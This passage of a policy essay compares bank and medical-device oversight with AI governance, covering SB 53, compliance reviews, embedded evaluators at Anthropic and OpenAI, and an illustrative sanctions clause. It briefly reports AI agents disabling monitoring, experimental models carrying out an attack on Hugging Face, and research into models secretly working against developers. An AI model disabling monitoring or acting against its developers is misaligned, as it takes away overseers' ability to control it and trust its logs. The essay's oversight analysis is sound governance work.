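Good records also can't replace evidence that regulators never required. Most medium-risk devices reach the American market because the manufacturer shows that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, often without a new clinical trial. The older device may have entered the market the same way. The clearance of Johnson & Johnson's first pelvic mesh for incontinence traced back to another company's product, which that company recalled in 1999. A manufacturer can document every step of this process and still know little about how the device will affect patients over ten years.

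Inspections are scarce as well. Keisha Thomas of the FDA's device centre told the conference that Eglovitch covered that the agency had done "just north of 100" under the new regulation by May 6, 2026. At that pace it would complete about 400 a year, in an industry with thousands of factories, though the first three months may have been unusually slow while inspectors learned the new rules. The most common problems were in risk management, followed by outsourcing and complaint handling. The inspector at Murrysville had cited Philips for all three, according to the observations and RegDataLab's record of the outcome, *Philips Respironics, Inc*.

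## Which finance and device rules could AI governance adopt?

AI governance could adopt the medical device rule that a missing record is itself a violation. It could also follow banking, where examiners work inside the largest institutions to find breaches. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators can publish much of what they find, but they cannot make a developer fix anything.

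### One missing assessment in three industries

Suppose a company releases a product without first completing the written risk assessment its own rules require. The product might be a bank's loan-approval model, a device maker's infusion pump, or a Californian AI developer's frontier model. In each case, the product works and harms nobody.

| | Bank | Device maker | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
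| Who finds the gap | Model reviewers or internal auditors, then examiners | Quality staff, then an FDA inspector | An employee, or an outsider who reads the release documents |
| How soon | Weeks or months at the largest banks | Before sale if the FDA asks for the assessment first; otherwise at the next inspection, perhaps years later | Within days if the assessment should have been public; perhaps never if it was internal |
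| What record exists | Usually a list of models and an approval file | A design file with nothing where the risk analysis belongs | A public report with a gap, plus whatever the company chose to keep |
| Whether the gap breaks the law | Probably not | Yes, and the pump is illegal to sell | Probably, under SB 53, if the company's framework promised the assessment |
| What follows | Usually advice, which the bank may decline | An inspector's observation, then perhaps a public warning letter or a court order | A remedy the company chooses, and a fine of up to $1 million if the attorney general sues |

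The bank would probably find the gap first, because it employs people to check its models and its examiners may already be on site. Under the 2026 standards, though, those examiners could do little unless the gap threatened the bank's finances or broke a law. The FDA has much clearer authority over the pump but may not visit the factory for years.

Outsiders can sometimes spot an AI developer's gap more easily than either of these, because SB 53 requires the developer to publish a summary of the assessment at release. The Midas Project noticed from OpenAI's published documents alone that the promised risk tiers were missing. Yet by early December, five months after the full release of GPT-5.6, California had brought no public case over the missing tiers.

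The device rule makes it illegal to sell a pump without its records, so a manufacturer that lacks them faces a penalty and also has a pump it can't legally sell. Under SB 53's penalty clause, the developer faces a penalty but the model stays on the market. A legislature could close this gap with one sentence forbidding a developer to offer a model until it has the assessment its framework requires. The European Commission already has the power to withdraw a model.

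### Who would look for the gap

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a paper led by researchers at GovAI, proposes that developers hire an independent reviewer to check whether they follow their own frameworks. It describes reviews at several levels of ambition, which would differ greatly in how well they handle the missing assessment.

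In the minimalist version, one of the four big accounting firms reads the company's policies and organisation charts. The company announces that a review took place, and releases continue whatever the result. This reviewer would learn that the policy requires an assessment but would not discover that one was missing. In a more ambitious version, the accountants work with an evaluation firm such as METR, read internal reports and interview staff. The company also delays some releases until it complies in a few key areas. These reviewers would probably find the missing assessment if they compared the list of releases with the list of assessments.

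Homewood and colleagues also suggest translating a framework into controls that a reviewer can check individually. The promise "we assess every model before release" might become three controls: the release software requires an assessment number, a named person signs the assessment, and the signature predates the launch. A reviewer can test each in an afternoon. If a promise is too vague to translate, the reviewer can still usefully report that nobody could determine compliance.

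A single firm with all the necessary skills is hard to find. The paper rates evaluation firms highly on AI expertise but poorly on experience with compliance reviews, while it rates the big accounting firms highly on compliance reviews but poorly on AI expertise. Reviewers also want to keep their clients, which gives them a reason to be lenient, so the paper recommends choosing a reviewer that doesn't sell the company other services.

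A yearly review, the interval in both of the paper's more demanding versions, would also be slow. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, by Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), cites an estimate that major model releases come about every 110 days. If an assessment were equally likely to go missing at any time of year, the reviewer would find out six months later on average, after one or two more releases.

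Gomez and colleagues propose an internal audit department that reports directly to the board. Its auditors could examine a model's behaviour, the systems around it, or how the company makes decisions. They consider audits of models the most direct, but the most expensive and the quickest to go out of date, because models and attacks on them change constantly. Audits of decision-making cost least and stay valid longest. A missing assessment is a failure of decision-making, so it is among the cheapest problems to look for. Software could compare the release log with the file of assessments every night.

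The EU Code requires signatories to make someone responsible for giving the board this kind of assurance, but lets them decide who does the work. Many seem to have much left to do, judging by how many frameworks Stelling and colleagues found lacking on internal audit. Using internal auditors means giving outsiders less access to sensitive files, but the company pays the auditors' salaries. JPMorgan's internal reviewers approved the flawed model behind the London Whale losses because the business wanted it. Auditors are safer from this pressure if only the board can dismiss them and if a regulator can read their reports, as FDA inspectors now can.

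A third proposal, from Kierans and colleagues, relies on lawsuits. It draws on liability rules for nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare, and would use safety documentation to help determine who pays after an AI disaster. This wouldn't help with the missing assessment, because nobody was harmed and so nobody would sue. But it could make audits and reviews more effective. If a company ignores a reviewer's report of a missing assessment, a later victim can use that report as evidence of negligence.

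Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that the same threat can discourage staff from talking to reviewers. They note that a law firm could do the review under attorney-client privilege, which can keep its findings out of court. That would encourage staff to speak openly, but the finding would put much less pressure on the company if the company could keep it secret. A narrower protection, like the one for air accident reports, would still let a court learn that the assessment was missing.

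### How well the rules fit AI

Financial and medical regulators can often compare a claim with a result. If a bank's model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default and 5% do, the prediction was wrong. AI governance has no equally settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute.

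This objection is strong against certifying that a model is safe, but much weaker against checking whether a company did what it promised, since an assessment either existed on the release date or didn't. However, reviewers may concentrate on dates and signatures because they are easy to check, and companies may respond with assessments that are on time but useless.

Even without an agreed standard, experts can catch bad reasoning in a report, while a checklist would record only that the report exists. In a May review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research was very low, but found that the report's evidence did not adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

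American officials also cannot withdraw a frontier AI developer's licence, because developers don't need one to release a model. Banks, by contrast, need a charter, and most medium- and high-risk medical devices need the FDA's permission. A state that wanted to stop a release would normally have to persuade a court. Licensing every model would also be difficult at the current pace of releases.

There are also few trained inspectors. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm that will evaluate Anthropic's models, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for independent evaluation. That could train many people, but Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund evaluators or what information they should see.

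Leading AI developers would be easier to inspect than banks and device factories. There are only a handful of them, rather than thousands, so a small inspectorate could visit each one several times a year. Records are also easier to keep, because software can automatically log when a model test began, which version it used and who approved the release. When a worker tests a pump's alarm, someone has to write down the result.

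Regulators shouldn't rely too heavily on these logs. The setting that switched off Anthropic's filters for its contractors also switched off the logging, and OpenAI found that its agents could disable monitoring. Inspectors would need an independent way to check that logging was on.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei pledged that embedded evaluators would verify Anthropic's "adherence to safety practices and commitments" and report incidents. He cited supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The next month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access. Altman had made a similar promise for OpenAI, which signed agreements with four assessors in November.

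The table compares three of the arrangements. It draws on EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo's publication terms come from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
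|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, with six staff | Four months, with six staff | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models, including at least one internal model, and selected tests |
| Publication | METR's findings, with no veto | Two reports | One report, covering released models only |
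| Redaction | Predefined categories, which Anthropic interprets | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Who sees an adverse finding | The public, subject to redactions | The public, subject to redactions | The public, subject to redactions; a board-level safety committee in full |

Anthropic's terms are clearly better than its earlier ones. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August Risk Report, they had only the company's internal report to work from. Anthropic could also veto publication, though it made no redactions.

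OpenAI grants narrower access, and Transluce says its own is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, criticised the assessors' narrow scopes and their lack of access to Slack, where staff talk to one another. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

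EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that the limits on Apollo's access might prevent it from determining whether OpenAI's models can act against users. But Apollo can tell the public what it could not examine, so readers should at least not mistake an inconclusive report for a clean one.

None of OpenAI's four assessors seems to have the job of checking whether the company follows its own framework. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes independent evaluations of alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Apollo will look for models that secretly work against their developers, and METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers. These projects are valuable, but an assessor could complete any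 of them without noticing a missing risk assessment.

Even if an engineer told Apollo about a broken safety commitment, Apollo would have difficulty publishing it. NPR reports that Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an engineer the company had not approved in advance. Apollo could then publish what the engineer said only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. Apollo could announce that OpenAI had refused to confirm a claim, though readers might not learn what the claim was. The rule protects OpenAI from false rumours, but an exception for claims about broken safety commitments would make the arrangement much more useful for enforcement.

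Transluce's terms have a different weakness, which is that it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Experimental models carried out the attack on Hugging Face in July. If Transluce found a similar danger in an unreleased model, it could warn the safety committee but not the public.

### What happens after a bad finding

Redactions have already limited what the public can learn. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern, but readers who doubt METR's conclusions can't check them. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, not only the predefined categories in its October terms.

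METR also published an unwelcome finding the same day. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research. The review may have contributed to this disclosure, but Anthropic also had strong legal reasons to correct its prospectus and had started to do so before METR published.

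After its criticism in May, METR expected Anthropic to revise its public report. So an adverse finding can lead to a better document or a public correction. But no known term of these arrangements requires the company to delay a release, discipline anyone or fix a problem by a certain date. Transluce's arrangement comes closest to such a requirement, because OpenAI has said since 2024 that the committee receiving Transluce's findings can delay a release.

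Embedded evaluators are therefore only partly comparable to bank examiners. Examiners can require a bank to correct serious problems, but they keep most findings secret. Embedded evaluators can tell the public about a problem but can't make the developer correct it. A developer can also decline to renew an evaluator's access, while a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

Gyges makes this one of his main objections to METR, along with its small staff and its social ties to AI company employees. He argues that the standards for accountants would disqualify some METR staff from auditing Anthropic. METR's published criticisms suggest that these ties haven't silenced it. But METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its reliance on good relations with companies influenced which redactions it contested. Even an honest evaluator can be selective about which disputes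 to pursue, and outsiders can't see the ones it avoids.

Wider access also creates security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite research that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole from it a key to public AI models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached no sensitive information but treated both incidents as near misses. Evaluators can reduce the risk by working at the developer's premises and on its equipment, as METR does at Anthropic.

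Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence, according to EconoTimes. The most useful change would be to let a public body choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on all developers. National banks already fund the OCC through fees but can't choose their examiners.

### A worked clause

Until the law changes, a company could set its own consequences for non-compliance, and two American documents are a good guide. Federal judges use the US Sentencing Guidelines to calculate a convicted company's fine, which can be lower if the company had an effective programme to prevent and detect crime. Prosecutors use the Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* to help decide whether to charge a company. Since 2023 it has included questions about "consequence management", meaning how a company investigates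 misconduct and disciplines those responsible.

Breaking a safety framework is usually not a crime, so neither document applies directly. The reduced fine is also extremely rare, with the US Sentencing Commission counting only 11 reductions among nearly 5,000 organisations sentenced between 1992 and 2021. Good programmes may still be useful, because companies that have them may be less likely to commit crimes or face charges. But the rarity of reductions is a reason to treat the documents as accumulated advice rather than proof of what works.

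The following clause is an illustration, not any company's policy:

*The safety compliance officer enters every suspected breach of the safety framework in a register within one working day and gives it a grade. Internal audit can raise the grade. Nobody may decide a case about their own conduct or their manager's. Consequences for a person also apply to any manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. A decision-maker may depart from the table only by recording the reason in the register.*

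| | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | Staff completed a required step but recorded it late or incompletely | Staff missed a required step by mistake | Someone knowingly skipped a step, or a team made a second Grade 2 breach within a year | Someone hid a breach, falsified a record or punished a person for reporting |
| Decision-maker | Safety compliance officer | Safety compliance officer, with internal audit's agreement | The board's safety committee | Independent directors, with outside lawyers |
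| Deadline for decision | 30 days | 14 days | 30 days | 60 days |
| Person | Guidance | No penalty for reporting it within three days of noticing; otherwise a written warning | Loses authority to approve releases, and a year's bonus | Dismissal, and recovery of three years' bonuses where the law allows |
| Model | Stays in use | Goes offline 72 hours after discovery unless staff complete the step or the safety committee signs a 14-day waiver | Goes offline at once, until staff complete the step and an outside reviewer checks it | As Grade 3, and the reviewer rechecks the person's other releases from the past year |
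| Company | Corrects the record | Repairs the release process | Releases no new frontier model until an outside reviewer confirms the repair | As Grade 3, and top executives lose a quarter of their bonuses |
| Record | Register entry | Register entry with the cause and remedy | Investigation file, kept for ten years | As Grade 3, with a hash lodged outside the company |
| Notice | The board, each quarter | The board and embedded evaluators, within 7 days | The regulator within 15 days; a public summary within 60 | The regulator within 72 hours; a public summary within 90 days |

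Suppose a release manager launches a model on Monday because she believes an assessment of an earlier version covers it. On Wednesday she realises it doesn't and reports the mistake. This is a Grade 2 breach, so she faces no penalty, but her colleagues have until Saturday to complete the assessment or get a waiver. If her messages show that she knew on Monday, the breach becomes Grade 3 and the model goes offline immediately.

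The clause extends penalties to managers because the Sentencing Guidelines call for discipline both for people who commit an offence and for those who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent or detect it. Otherwise a company could punish an engineer for a violation but not the executive who set an impossible deadline. Under the commentary to the Guidelines, suitable discipline also depends on the case, so decision-makers can depart from the table. They must record their reasons, which makes a pattern of favouritism easier to spot.

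The Guidelines call for the person who runs a compliance programme to have direct access to the board. A company usually loses the fine reduction if a senior executive took part in the offence, with an exception that depends partly on the person running the programme reporting directly to the board. For the same reason, the clause sends the most serious cases to directors rather than the chief executive, whose involvement is a weak point of Anthropic's present process. The notice deadlines reflect another condition, that a company loses the reduction if it unreasonably delays reporting an offence to the government.

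In its guidance, the Justice Department asks prosecutors to consider whether a company applies discipline consistently and whether it has actually withheld or recovered pay, since a rule that merely allows these things is not enough. A director can use the register to count how often junior and senior staff received the same penalty for the same grade. The department also recognises that publicising discipline inside a company can deter others, so the company should give all staff each Grade 3 or 4 summary with names removed.

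Neither document explains what to do with an AI model. The automatic shutdown follows the US government's memo on its own high-impact AI, and the freeze on new releases works like the asset cap on Wells Fargo. The penalties rise with intent and repetition, as in Ostrom's graduated sanctions, but a knowing breach starts at Grade 3 because the first serious accident could be catastrophic.

### How a company could evade the clause

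The simplest way around the clause would be to call a deliberate breach a mistake. The difference between Grade 2 and Grade 3 depends on what somebody knew, and a manager under pressure can avoid asking. Internal audit can raise the grade, but it will usually need messages or witnesses to prove knowledge. A company could make knowledge easier to prove by requiring the manager to confirm in the release software that the assessment exists, since a false confirmation would be hard to pass off as a misunderstanding.

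A team could also write a one-page assessment on the morning of the release. The clause punishes a missing assessment much more reliably than a bad one. It would help to require minimum contents, such as the version tested, the results and any dissent, and to have an embedded evaluator read a random sample of assessments. Even with both measures, a determined team could still write a long document with little thought in it.

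A company could also use the definition of a release to avoid the duty, by calling a launch a "preview" or limiting it to selected partners. Readers disagreed, for example, about whether Anthropic had publicly deployed Mythos Preview. It would be safer to apply the duty to the first use by anyone outside the team that built the model. A company could rewrite the framework the day before a release, so changes that weaken a duty should apply only to models released at least 30 days later.

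Waivers could also become routine. If the committee signed a new one every two weeks, the model would never go offline. The clause should allow only one waiver per breach and require the company to publish how many it granted each year. Executives could recover a lost bonus through a higher salary or a new grant of shares. Directors can prevent this only if they compare total pay before and after the penalty.

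The hardest problem is that the board can ignore the clause or repeal it. A company could make this riskier by including the clause in the framework it publishes under SB 53. If the board then failed to take a model offline as promised, the attorney general could treat this as a separate violation from the missing assessment. The company's lawyers would probably advise leaving the clause out for that reason.
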